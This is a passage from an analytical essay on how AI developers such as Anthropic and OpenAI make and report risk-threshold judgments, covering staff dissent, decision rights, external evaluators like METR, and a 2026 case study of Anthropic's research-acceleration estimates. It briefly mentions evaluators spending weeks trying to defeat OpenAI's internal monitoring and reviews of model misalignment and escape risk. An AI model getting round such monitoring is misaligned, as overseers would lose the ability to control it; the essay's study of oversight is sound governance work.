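At Anthropic, the executives who approve a Risk Report also receive the staff's criticism of the draft. After approval, they send the report, their decision and the criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect some of the company's directors and have no financial stake in it. At least 200 employees receive the final report without redactions. Other staff with regular clearance see a version with few redactions.

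Employees can also report possible breaches of the policy, anonymously if they wish. They can choose who receives the report, and one option is an executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic promises to investigate each report, document what it finds, protect the employee from retaliation and update the board every quarter. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

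An employee who thinks a close judgment went the wrong way hasn't necessarily found a breach of the policy. Her objection counts as criticism of the draft, and the policy provides no review panel, written answer or appeal for it. The board and the Trust will usually see the objection only after the executives have decided.

Anthropic publishes a redacted Risk Report, but has not committed to publishing the internal criticism, the number of staff who disagreed or the number of reported breaches. It says only that it may publicly disclose a confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. Organisations that carry out a full external review must state publicly where they disagree with the report, so their dissent is more likely to become public than an employee's.

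OpenAI's arrangements are broadly similar. Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, the company documents the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation. Staff can report suspected violations under a separate policy on raising concerns, which includes an anonymous hotline. The framework doesn't appear to require OpenAI to publish disagreements within the group. Google DeepMind sends important cases to internal councils under its Frontier Safety Framework, which also doesn't appear to commit the company to a public record of dissent.

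California's Senate Bill 53 bars developers from punishing covered employees for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe what she reports. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and share reports and responses with their officers and directors at least every quarter.

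The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it should cover staff who test models but perhaps not a programmer who happens to notice a problem. A tester who knows that the company changed a valid result from 62 to 57 before publishing it could report a misleading statement, but one who only thinks the cut-off should have been 55 would find it harder to show a violation or a specific danger. Neither report would create a public record of dissent, because the law protects disclosure to particular people and doesn't require the company to publish what they learn.

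### Staged, missing and ignored dissent

A company that wants credit for disagreement can assign someone to disagree. Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers tested how well this works in *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (2001). They compared groups in which one person genuinely held a minority view with groups in which someone played devil's advocate. Depending on the version of the role, the others didn't know what the devil's advocate really thought, knew that she agreed with the position she argued, or knew that she disagreed with it. Genuine dissent prompted more and better solutions than any version of the devil's advocate role.

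This suggests that a company can't replace an employee who believes the model is dangerous with one whose job is to say so. Devil's advocates may still be useful, since the comparison was with real dissenters, and a person assigned to find faults in a biology test may well find some. Anthropic's request for criticism of its drafts could attract real dissenters or devil's advocates. An outsider who read "staff raised several weaknesses, which we addressed" couldn't tell which of them had raised the weaknesses.

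Dissent can also go unrecorded because people are afraid to object. When NASA was preparing its first shuttle flight after Columbia, and was already trying to change its culture, engineers sent internal documents to a newspaper. A shuttle manager said he was disheartened that they had bypassed NASA's channels and feared retribution, according to *NASA Disputes Claims of Lowered Risk Standards for Shuttle*. NASA's safety office now tells managers to seek out dissent, and acknowledges in *Dissenting Opinions* that sound objections before past accidents "were never heard by decision-makers". An empty record can therefore mean either that everyone agreed or that nobody dared to object. A confidential staff survey can help distinguish the two, provided someone other than the managers concerned runs it.

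Managers can also record an objection, answer it politely and carry on, or the review can finish too late to matter. In one NRC case, an emergency generator exploded during a test at the Palo Verde nuclear plant. The plant's licence let the reactor run for 10 days with only one of its two generators working, and the owner asked for 21 days and then 62. NRC approved the requests, and staff then filed differing professional opinions challenging the approval. Lochbaum (2017) reports in *NRC's Decision Making* that the review panel thought one of the owner's assumptions about risk was unrealistic. On the schedule in the 2023 directive, such a review would take about three times as long as the 62 days, so even a ruling fully in the staff's favour would have come too late to affect the reactor. An AI developer that reviewed objections only after a release would have the same problem.

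A team can overrule an objection in good faith, since the dissenter may be wrong. How well the team answers the objection is more informative. A motivated team can easily write that it "considered all views", but would find it harder to explain why it rechecked 62 passes but no failures, especially if the dissenter could reply.

Without a record of disagreement, outsiders tend to rely on public resignations. Someone who gives up a well-paid job over safety is probably sincere. But those who leave are self-selected, and may be the most alarmed or just the ones who can afford to go. If a developer has 100 safety staff and one resigns in protest, outsiders can't tell whether two others shared her view or 40 did. Contracts can also stop people who leave from speaking out. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI's exit agreements barred former staff from criticising the company and put their vested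 shares at risk if they refused to sign. OpenAI then dropped the practice, but before that the public had heard mainly from people willing to risk a lot of money.

### What a developer could publish

A useful public record would be short. With each close judgment, the developer could publish the number of people who disagreed, their reasons and its response. It would also need to publish how many people it had asked, since three dissenters out of five mean something different from three out of 200. An entry might read:

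> Twelve staff with relevant expertise saw the full results, and each recorded a view before discussing them. Three thought the chance that the model had crossed the threshold was above 5%. Two of them believed the testers had given up too early on the laboratory tasks. We repeated those tasks with twice as many attempts. The score rose from 54 to 57, and one of the two still disagrees.

Each part would make the record harder to manipulate. If staff write down their views before a discussion, a senior colleague can't talk them into agreement first. Asking for a probability avoids the weakness of Anthropic's survey, where 1% and 49% counted as the same answer. Reporting who still disagrees shows whether the response satisfied those who objected. The developer should choose the reviewers before it has the results, or it could dilute three expert objections by asking another 50 people who know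 little about biology.

If the developer published the record of disagreement, colleagues in a team of four could probably identify the one dissenter, which might discourage her from speaking. Some of the dissenters' reasons would also reveal how to misuse the model. The developer could instead give the full record to an outside reviewer and publish a summary that the dissenters had approved. It would also help if managers had to explain decisions that went against expert advice, as they do at the Food and Drug Administration. Harrison reports that staff there gave better survey responses after the agency made differing opinions much more visible.

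A developer's lawyers may resist recording disagreement, because a record that three experts thought a model was over the threshold would help anyone arguing that the company's public statement was misleading or unreasonable. Even a developer whose judgments are honest therefore has a reason to keep no record, so the absence of one is fairly weak evidence of bias. Publishing the dissent with the judgment would reduce the legal risk, because readers could hardly claim that the company had hidden it.

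The developer should also review old objections. NRC's *Differing Professional Views or Opinions* (2002) describes a panel the agency set up in 2001 to review every differing opinion since 1994 and identify employees whose dissent had contributed significantly but had not been adequately recognized. An AI developer could do this each year, once it knows more about what its models can do, and publish how often the dissenters were right.

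## Who makes the decision, and who can overrule it?

An employee who objects to a threshold judgment has to persuade whoever holds the decision rights, meaning the formal power to make, block or reverse that judgment. Companies often list several bodies that take part, but their powers differ. Executives can ignore a body that only advises them. A body whose approval they need can stop them by refusing it. A body with a veto can block a decision even when nobody has asked for its opinion.

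At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the people who make the decision all work for the company:

| Developer | Who advises | Who approves | Who can block or reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Staff who draft and criticise the Risk Report, and usually some trusted outsiders | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, when the case relies heavily on the risk from rivals |
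| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive, or someone he designates | Board, with oversight by its Safety and Security Committee |
| Google DeepMind | Safety and testing staff | Internal councils, such as the AGI Safety Council | The framework doesn't appear to name a separate body |

Anthropic requires its board and the Trust to approve a Risk Report only when "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. This is the argument that a model adds relatively little danger because other companies' models already pose much of it. The argument is easy to abuse, so requiring extra approval makes sense, but most close calls don't depend on it. If a model scores 57 against a cut-off of 60, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can conclude that the risk is low and approve the report by themselves. If it scores 62 and they want to go ahead because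 of what rivals are doing, they also need the board and the Trust to agree, which gives them a small extra reason to prefer a score below the cut-off.

Anthropic's duty to get outside review has a similar flaw. The company must complete a full external review if a Risk Report covers "highly capable" models and its public version leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk. But a model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated research. If the company finds that a model is below the threshold, it therefore has no duty to let outsiders check that finding. The Trust can fill this gap by requesting an outside review.

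The Responsible Scaling Officer also decides what the policy means when its wording is unclear. In the earlier example of soft defection, a developer started reading "score" as the average of several runs instead of the best one. At Anthropic, the officer who ruled on that reading would also be one of the two people approving the model. The board must approve changes to the policy, but a new interpretation isn't formally a change. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether staff followed the main procedures, but the review doesn't cover whether they reached the right answer.

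OpenAI's board has more formal power. Under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, it can reverse the leadership's decisions. OpenAI said in September 2024 that the board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a release until the committee was satisfied about safety. The attorneys general of California and Delaware made the committee's oversight part of their agreements with OpenAI when the company restructured in October 2025. OpenAI does not firmly require the advisory step, having written only that determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group.

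The formal power to overrule a decision is useful only if the people who hold it can use it and keep their positions. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted against him lost their seats. The dispute wasn't about a threshold judgment, but it may make directors more reluctant to block a valuable model.

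Nearly every developer lets its own executives decide, so outsiders can't use this to tell honest developers from motivated ones. But there is good evidence from another industry on how much a different arrangement would improve the judgments.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many factories to have a private auditor measure their pollution. The factories used to choose and pay their auditors. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system over two years. They reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

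The researchers randomly chose 233 of 473 factories for a new audit system and left the other 240 under the existing one. Under the new system, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers then repeated the measurements at a random sample of sites. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

Under the old system, the auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of factories were over the limit for particulates, the fine matter in chimney smoke, but repeat measurements found that 59% were. At least 52 of every 93 factories that passed should therefore have failed, so the regulator could not rely on a pass.

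Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a false pass. The difference remained when the researchers compared the same audit firms under both systems, so it wasn't just because better firms got the work. The factories also responded to the more honest reports by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. This was modest compared with the differences between factories, but most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

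The researchers simultaneously changed who chose the auditor, who paid him and who checked his work, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. It is also better evidence about dishonesty than about motivated reasoning, because an auditor who repeatedly reports readings just under the limit for chimneys well over it probably knows the readings are false.

In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010), Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman asked participants to estimate the value of a fictional company that was up for sale. Some played the buyer or the seller, and others played an auditor for one side. The auditors' estimates leaned towards their client's interest. The researchers also asked for private estimates and paid participants for coming close to the view of impartial experts. The private estimates leaned the same way, which suggests that the auditors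 believed their biased figures.

This was a laboratory exercise with little at stake, whereas a real auditor has a reputation to protect. But the result fits the lawsuit experiment, in which people became biased while reading the file. If that is right, rewarding a reviewer for accuracy at the end will probably achieve less than ensuring she never has a client.

### What carries over to AI

Gujarat's auditors measured emissions against a legal limit in milligrams per cubic metre, and a second engineer could check their reading by putting a probe in the same chimney. Reviewers of AI models lack that advantage. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing AI companies is "putting the cart before the horse". She argues that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and that nobody has settled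 how to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. She would rather companies published their evidence so that a wider group can work out what the standards should be.

Her objection is strong for vague thresholds but weaker for the steps staff take to judge whether a model meets them. An auditor may be unable to say whether a model gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice, but can check whether staff regraded only the passes, or whether they tested a version of the model with its refusals removed.

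Outsiders could also check whether a developer's own scores bunch just below its cut-offs. A few such scores mean little, but a repeated pattern would be much harder to explain innocently if somebody else's repeat tests of the same models gave widely spread scores. There are currently too few published scores with numerical cut-offs to try this, and hardly any repeat tests.

### METR's changing terms

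In 2026, METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. Anthropic chose the reviewer, supplied the unpublished evidence and could veto the result. METR received the first material on March 6, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25 and a full draft on April 14, and published the review in May.

Anthropic did not use its veto or redact anything, though METR had concluded that the evidence in the report was inadequate. Anthropic had also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never appeared. Both choices are fair evidence of good faith.

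But a veto can influence a review even if no one uses it. METR was unusually frank about such pressures in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a separate pilot with several companies. It stood by its conclusions, but disclosed that it had set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and had avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It had also sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Any careful reviewer might do the same, so readers can't tell how much difference METR's relationships with the companies made.

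Money isn't the main source of this pressure. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments and relies on donations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it can afford to lose any one company's goodwill. It can't easily do without access, though. The companies let it use their models free of charge, and only they hold the internal data. A factory in Gujarat could punish a strict auditor by hiring someone else, and an AI developer can do much the same by sharing less the next time. (Donors may have preferences too. People who give money to study AI risk may be more pleased by an alarming report than a reassuring one.)

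The veto still applied in the autumn to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), because the reviewers had begun before the terms changed. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the August Risk Report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic again made no redactions.

For the November assessment of its research speed, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so readers at least knew they were seeing only part of the case.

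METR had much more information this time. According to thezvi, it had benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and about 15 interviews with staff. Two Anthropic researchers also spent a lot of time collecting data and doing analysis for the project, and in a few cases the company withheld information it considered too sensitive. The people METR was checking therefore still partly decided what it saw, whereas the engineers in Gujarat took their own readings.

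### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Amodei promised to place outside evaluators inside Anthropic, and OpenAI said it would do something similar. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first team on October 15. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, though the company may remove only narrow kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models are built.

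METR can also describe in general terms what Anthropic removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified, as UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports. METR is so far the only evaluator with these terms. Anthropic plans three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, do narrower reviews and still need permission to publish.

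Few motivated developers would want to offer this much. A reviewer who can read internal messages might find the original count of 62, and Anthropic couldn't use the listed exceptions to hide it. The offer is therefore better evidence of good faith than a published promise to be careful, though the evidence will be stronger once METR has published something unwelcome to Anthropic under these terms.

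Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors that regulators station in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic, because bank inspections have teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he told Global Security Mag in *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of documents, and wants more people added as the models improve.

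Bank examiners also have power that METR's team lacks. An examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to change what it does, and the bank can't remove her. METR's team is on site because Anthropic invited it, and it has no right to stop anything.

The table compares these arrangements with the reformed system in Gujarat:

| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Who sees the data | Who may publish | Who can act on a bad result |
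|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's reformed audits | Researchers, at random | A central fund | Auditors, and engineers who repeat some readings | Auditors report to the regulator | The regulator |
| METR, spring 2026 | Anthropic | METR's donors | METR, as far as Anthropic shares it | METR, unless Anthropic vetoes | Anthropic |
| METR, November 2026 | Anthropic | METR's donors | METR, with some exceptions | METR, after broad redactions | Anthropic |
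| METR's embedded team | Anthropic | METR's donors | METR, much as an employee would | METR, after narrow redactions | Anthropic |

The right to publish has improved greatly in half a year, while the first and last columns haven't changed. Anthropic's policy puts some limits on who it can choose to review a Risk Report. Reviewers can't have a financial stake in the company or close personal ties to its staff, their income and reputation shouldn't depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them, and the Trust has to approve them. These rules should keep out the worst candidates, but assigning reviewers at random would do more, because a reviewer who was harsh on one company wouldn't have to worry about getting her next job.

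Very few organisations can do this work, which makes a lottery difficult but not impossible. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a body independent of them could assign evaluators to companies each year. A second evaluator could repeat a small part of the work. METR already has experience outside Anthropic. In October, it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

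### Accords and audit laws

In September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which extends outside review to more companies. By Anthropic's account, the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. The word "partner" suggests that each company will choose its own. Because the accord is voluntary, a company that chose a lenient auditor or withheld the findings would risk embarrassment but not a penalty. The accord changes little for a developer like Anthropic, which already offers more, but it could matter more for companies that had allowed no outside review.

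An audit law like the one Illinois has adopted stops developers from skipping audits altogether. That helps, but factories in Gujarat were also legally required to have audits, and the old system still produced more false passes than true ones. Anyone judging an audit law should therefore look first at who selects and pays the auditor, then at whether the auditor can see internal test records, whether the public can read the report, and what happens after a bad report. A law that lets the developer decide the first two could recreate the market that Duflo and her colleagues found, with the added drawback that a legally required pass looks more trustworthy than a voluntary one.

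### Should outsiders have the last word?

The people who built a model usually know it best. They have watched it in training, know which tests give odd results and can tell a real weakness from a fault in the tools. METR's experience supports this. It changed its mind several times while studying what might slow Anthropic's research down, as it received more detailed information, and was still unsure at the end. An outsider with a veto and a month to prepare could easily block the wrong model.

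Outsiders also don't bear the harm of delay. In the earlier calculation, wrongly clearing a model did 20 times as much harm as needless safeguards, so a 5% chance that the model was over the threshold justified acting. Suppose an outside body gets all the blame for a disaster but feels only a tenth of the harm from delay. For that body the ratio is 200 to 1, so it would intervene at a chance of about 0.5% and hold back many models that should be on sale.

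The same arithmetic applies to the developer. If it bears all the losses from waiting but only a tenth of the harm from a disaster, the ratio it faces is 2 to 1, and it won't act until the chance of disaster reaches 33%. Both the developer and outsiders might read the evidence perfectly and still choose badly. Giving outsiders the final say would replace one distorted incentive with another, and the better choice depends on which distortion is larger and which mistakes the public can recover from.

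Outsiders can improve a judgment without making it. Gujarat's auditors never had the power to close a factory, and the reform worked by making their reports more accurate. An AI evaluator could do something similar with fairly little work. For the team that changed five of 62 passes to failures, a reviewer could pick 20 of the 100 answers at random and compare the original marks with the final ones. That sample would have about a 68% chance of including at least one of the five changed marks, and a sample of 40 would have about a 93% chance. The reviewer needs the original marking sheets and some knowledge of the subject, but needn't understand the model as well as its makers do. Staff who expect such a check also have a good reason to mark passes and failures by the same standard.

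This reply is weaker for AI, because an evaluator's report on a model goes back to the company that wants to release it, while the accurate reports in Gujarat went to a regulator with no stake in the factories. An evaluator who cannot veto a release therefore relies on someone outside the company being able to use the report. Publishing it helps, because investors, journalists and regulators can then read it. In California, a developer that dismissed a published warning without a good answer would also find it harder to argue that its statement about the risk had been reasonable.

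Letting a reviewer delay a release might capture much of the benefit of a veto with fewer drawbacks. For example, a reviewer who disagreed with a close judgment could delay the release by two weeks, during which the company would have to publish a reply. The company would keep the final decision, and a mistaken objection would set it back only those two weeks. This would work only if the review came before the decision. Under Anthropic's policy, external reviewers receive a Risk Report after the executives have approved it, within a week of when the board and the Trust receive it. They then have 30 days to comment. The company says it will try to move towards finishing external review before the board and the Trust do their reviews, and may later require this.

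## The criteria applied to Anthropic's research-acceleration threshold in 2026

Anthropic judged twice in the second half of 2026 whether it had reached its own threshold for automated research. The disputed part of the threshold is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, roughly two years' worth in one year, plausibly caused by AI. In August, the company said it had not reached that point. On November 10, nine days before its shares began trading, it said it had. Between the two announcements, METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's data, so outsiders know more about this judgment than about almost any other.

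### "Less than a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its second Risk Report under the current policy on August 14. Enterprise DNA's *Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says the report covers February 24 to July 15, so the question is whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July.

Anthropic acknowledged that AI had made its research significantly faster, but did not believe the work was going twice as fast as it would have without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). A LessWrong post, *AI hallucinating misleading information* (2026), quotes a slightly different standard from the same report, "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". The first standard compares today's pace with what it would be today without AI, and the second compares it with the pace before AI assistance. The policy requires a doubling by both standards, so falling short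 on either meant the threshold was not met.

Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it was less confident in this rating than before because models had saturated its best task-based tests.

The public report said that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2", as quoted by the podcast host Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). Readers learned how much less on November 5, when METR published two reports. One was the assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was moving. The other reviewed the research section of the August report, which METR had read in both its public and private versions.

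Figures in the private version implied that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before, and Anthropic wrote there that a figure above 2 seemed plausible. According to KSL, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR also said redactions prevented it from giving more detailed estimates.

The public statement, "less than a factor of 2", was true at 1.97, but it would also have been true at 1.2, which is roughly what some well-informed people had in mind. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi, and said after METR's report that he had been seriously wrong. He may have made that forecast before August, but the public statement would not have corrected it.

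If the same sentence had appeared in a share prospectus, the Supreme Court's test for misleading omissions would have applied. Anthropic could have sincerely believed it was below the threshold and still have misled readers by not telling them its own estimate was within 2% of the threshold. In its defence, the company could point to the doubts it expressed in public and to its right to leave out some contrary facts.

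METR was less critical of the judgment than of the description. It agreed that the risk was low. It thought it plausible that the threshold had been crossed by July 15, but most of the researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. METR's researchers had no shares to sell and still leaned the same way as Anthropic's, so it is hard to argue that only bias could have produced the August answer.

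### Three months of estimates

In the autumn, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released on September 22, and at about 1.7 times in the card for Haiku 5.5, a smaller model.

METR's estimate on November 5, based on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, was 1.9. This was higher than the figure in the Haiku card because METR included models that Anthropic had not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Three of these models were recent, and according to The Indian Express, their training finished in July, in August or September, and in September or October.

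METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the speed-up, and attributed about 80% of it to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. Its staff disagreed among themselves, but most of those on the project came to believe that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

Throughout this period, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. According to the National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026), the company submitted a confidential draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the U.S. market regulator, on June 1 and filed a public version on October 26. An amendment on November 2 filled in most of the missing financial figures. The August Risk Report therefore came out while the SEC was reviewing the draft.

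On November 9, Anthropic released a new model in two versions, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. In the system card, it concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not met the research threshold. The next day, it amended its prospectus again. The new version set a price range of $70 to $78 a share for an offering of up to $64.4 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). In the same version, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold.

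Zinner writes that Anthropic based that statement on the models it expected to build, while Rodriguez reports that it also cited its current pace. If Anthropic relied only on expected models, the two November statements are consistent, because a company can believe that its newest product falls short and that the next one won't. If the current pace was already enough, the previous day's finding needs further explanation. The threshold concerns the speed of the company's research, and its researchers had better models to work with than the one it was selling, which could explain that finding.

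In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised on November 5 that the company would publish its own analysis of its pace, including where it stood against its policy, "in the coming weeks". Anthropic doesn't appear to have published this by the start of December.

### The chance that progress had doubled

METR estimated a speed-up of 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This can be turned into a rough probability by assuming that the natural logarithm of the speed-up follows a bell curve, which suits ratios because halving and doubling are equally large changes on a logarithmic scale. The logarithms of 1.5 and 2.8 are 0.62 apart, and a 95% interval is 3.92 standard deviations wide, so one standard deviation is about 0.16. The logarithm of 2 is 0.05 above that of 1.9, or about a third of a standard deviation. This gives about a 37% chance that the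 true figure is above 2.

That is probably a little low. METR's interval extends further above 1.9 than below it, even on a logarithmic scale, and a curve with an upper half widened to match gives about 40%. METR's overall judgment, which also drew on evidence that Anthropic redacted, was "around twice", and METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. That judgment puts the chance close to even.

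The other published estimates came without a usable interval. If each of them was about as uncertain as METR's, the chances would be:

| Estimate | Where it comes from | Chance that the true figure is above 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | METR's index scores, allowing for a one-off jump with Mythos | 1% |
| 1.7 | The Haiku 5.5 card | 15% |
| 1.9 | METR, including unreleased models | 37% |
| 1.97 | Anthropic's private figures in August | 46% |

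The last row shows that the August judgment had a narrow margin. Anthropic said "less than 2", but its own numbers put the chance of that not far from 50%.

The 1.4 figure comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. Rodriguez relays his argument that Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and that such a run usually brings a single jump in ability. Fitting a straight line through that jump makes it look like a faster pace. Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, replied that the index scores were the main evidence Anthropic had left unredacted, but not METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR had also repeated the analysis with other statistical methods and other sets of benchmarks and models, and nearly every version gave a result around 2. But anyone who doubts the redacted evidence, or hasn't seen it, can reasonably stay closer to Ord's figure.

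A speed-up above 2 on the index would not be enough to meet the policy's definition, which requires "overall" capabilities to have accelerated, because the index mostly measures tasks that are easy to mark. METR also warns that Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. If a fair baseline were a fifth higher, the estimate of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6.

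The result also depends on how much of the speedup AI caused. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, other causes alone would have raised the pace to 1.18 times the old rate. Progress is then only 1.9 ÷ 1.18, or about 1.6, times as fast as it would be without AI, and the chance of a true doubling falls to about 9%. But research usually gets harder as a field advances. If Anthropic would have slowed down without AI, then AI has contributed more than this calculation assumes, and the chance is higher than 9%. The policy doesn't give a method for estimating the pace without AI, so two careful people could use METR's data and disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

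### Scoring the five criteria

The table gives an honest and a motivated reading of the main facts.

| Criterion | Fact | Honest reading | Motivated reading | Which it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | Anthropic published the definition on July 8 and applied it in August and November | It kept to its own rule | It wrote the rule when it could already see its pace, and left the choice of index open | Honest, slightly |
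| Applied alike | In August, it considered acceleration short of full automation, which it had neglected in February | It accepted METR's criticism | The old argument had become untenable | Honest, slightly |
| Applied alike | The figures in its autumn cards were below its private August figure | It did not want to reveal data on unreleased models | It published the comfortable numbers | Neither |
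| Inconclusive results | An estimate of 1.97 counted as below the line | METR's researchers mostly leaned the same way | The permissive default suited the company | Neither |
| Dissent | Only the private version said that exceeding 2 was plausible | Explaining it would have meant revealing secret figures | The company preferred readers not to know | Motivated, moderately |
| Who decides | METR got extensive access and could publish its conclusions | Anthropic wanted a real check | It wanted credit before the share sale | Honest, moderately |
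| Who decides | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative | It feared helping rivals go faster | It wanted to obscure how close it was | Neither |
| Who decides | The November filing said the threshold was met | The evidence had changed | Silence had become riskier than disclosure | Honest, slightly |

The July definition committed Anthropic to measuring progress in AI rather than staff productivity. On the day it took effect, Thomas Kwa of METR published an estimate of how much more each Anthropic researcher was getting done. Kwa (2026) started from the company's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If the code was of similar quality, every economic model he tried implied that coding tools alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. Colleagues at METR disagreed, and only Claude had checked the mathematics.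 By October, staff using the best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, though METR regarded these informal polls as very weak evidence. Under a rule based on staff productivity, somebody could have argued that Anthropic had crossed the threshold long before August. Anthropic had committed to its measure before the polls, so it can't be accused of switching in response to them.

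Anthropic had not committed itself to which models it would count. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher than the Haiku card's 1.7 mainly because METR included models that nobody outside the company could use. A company that always reports on released models will report the lower figure whenever its internal models are improving faster. It can do this out of habit rather than bias, so the table counts the autumn cards for neither side. A sentence in each card giving Anthropic's estimate with internal models included would have told readers far more, without having to reveal how Anthropic trained them.

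### August's missing forecast

Anthropic treated inconclusive results differently in the two judgments. In August, it had an estimate just below 2 and thought a higher figure plausible, but counted this as not crossing. In November, it treated its expectations as enough to count as crossing. Under the cautious default, with the losses assumed earlier, a 5% chance of crossing would have been enough to act on. Every row in the table of estimates except Ord's meets that standard. Caution would have had fairly minor downsides in this case, because the current policy doesn't require Anthropic to pause when it meets the threshold.

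The August answer is harder to explain because the policy's wording, "observe or expect", required Anthropic to consider future progress as well as past progress. If the pace was 1.97 and rising, the next model or two would probably raise it above 2, and the first of the three unreleased models had finished training in July. Anthropic could have made much the same argument in August that it made in November.

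Anthropic may have answered no in good faith. METR saw a strong trend in the autumn partly because two more models had finished training by then. In August, Anthropic had fewer data points and may have thought, as Ord does, that Mythos was a one-off. METR had access to Anthropic's forecasts for a future model, but the public account doesn't show when staff made them. If staff had already forecast a pace above 2 in July or early August, the motivated reading would be much more convincing. If they expected the pace to fall back, Anthropic was right to answer no.

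### What the redactions hid

METR submitted an assessment of about 100 pages, which Anthropic had the right to redact and did so heavily. The public version includes a table of the evidence that METR could and could not discuss. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German repost of the assessment, includes METR's admission that the public would have to rely on METR's judgment far more than was ideal.

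This was a change from the spring. In its pilot report covering February and March, METR said that no redacted information was important to its conclusions about any of the four companies, apart from exceptions noted in the text. The contrast looks bad. METR has said that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously, so Anthropic removed material that pointed to the less convenient answer.

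But the subject had also changed, from whether AI agents might escape control in the pilot to what makes Anthropic's research go faster in the autumn assessment. A competitor would most like to read about the second subject, which makes McCandlish's commercial explanation more plausible and the redactions nearly worthless as evidence of motive.

Someone without a commercial interest could compare the full report with the published version and check whether each redaction protects a technique, as McCandlish's explanation implies, or only hides a number that would have embarrassed the company. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full report.

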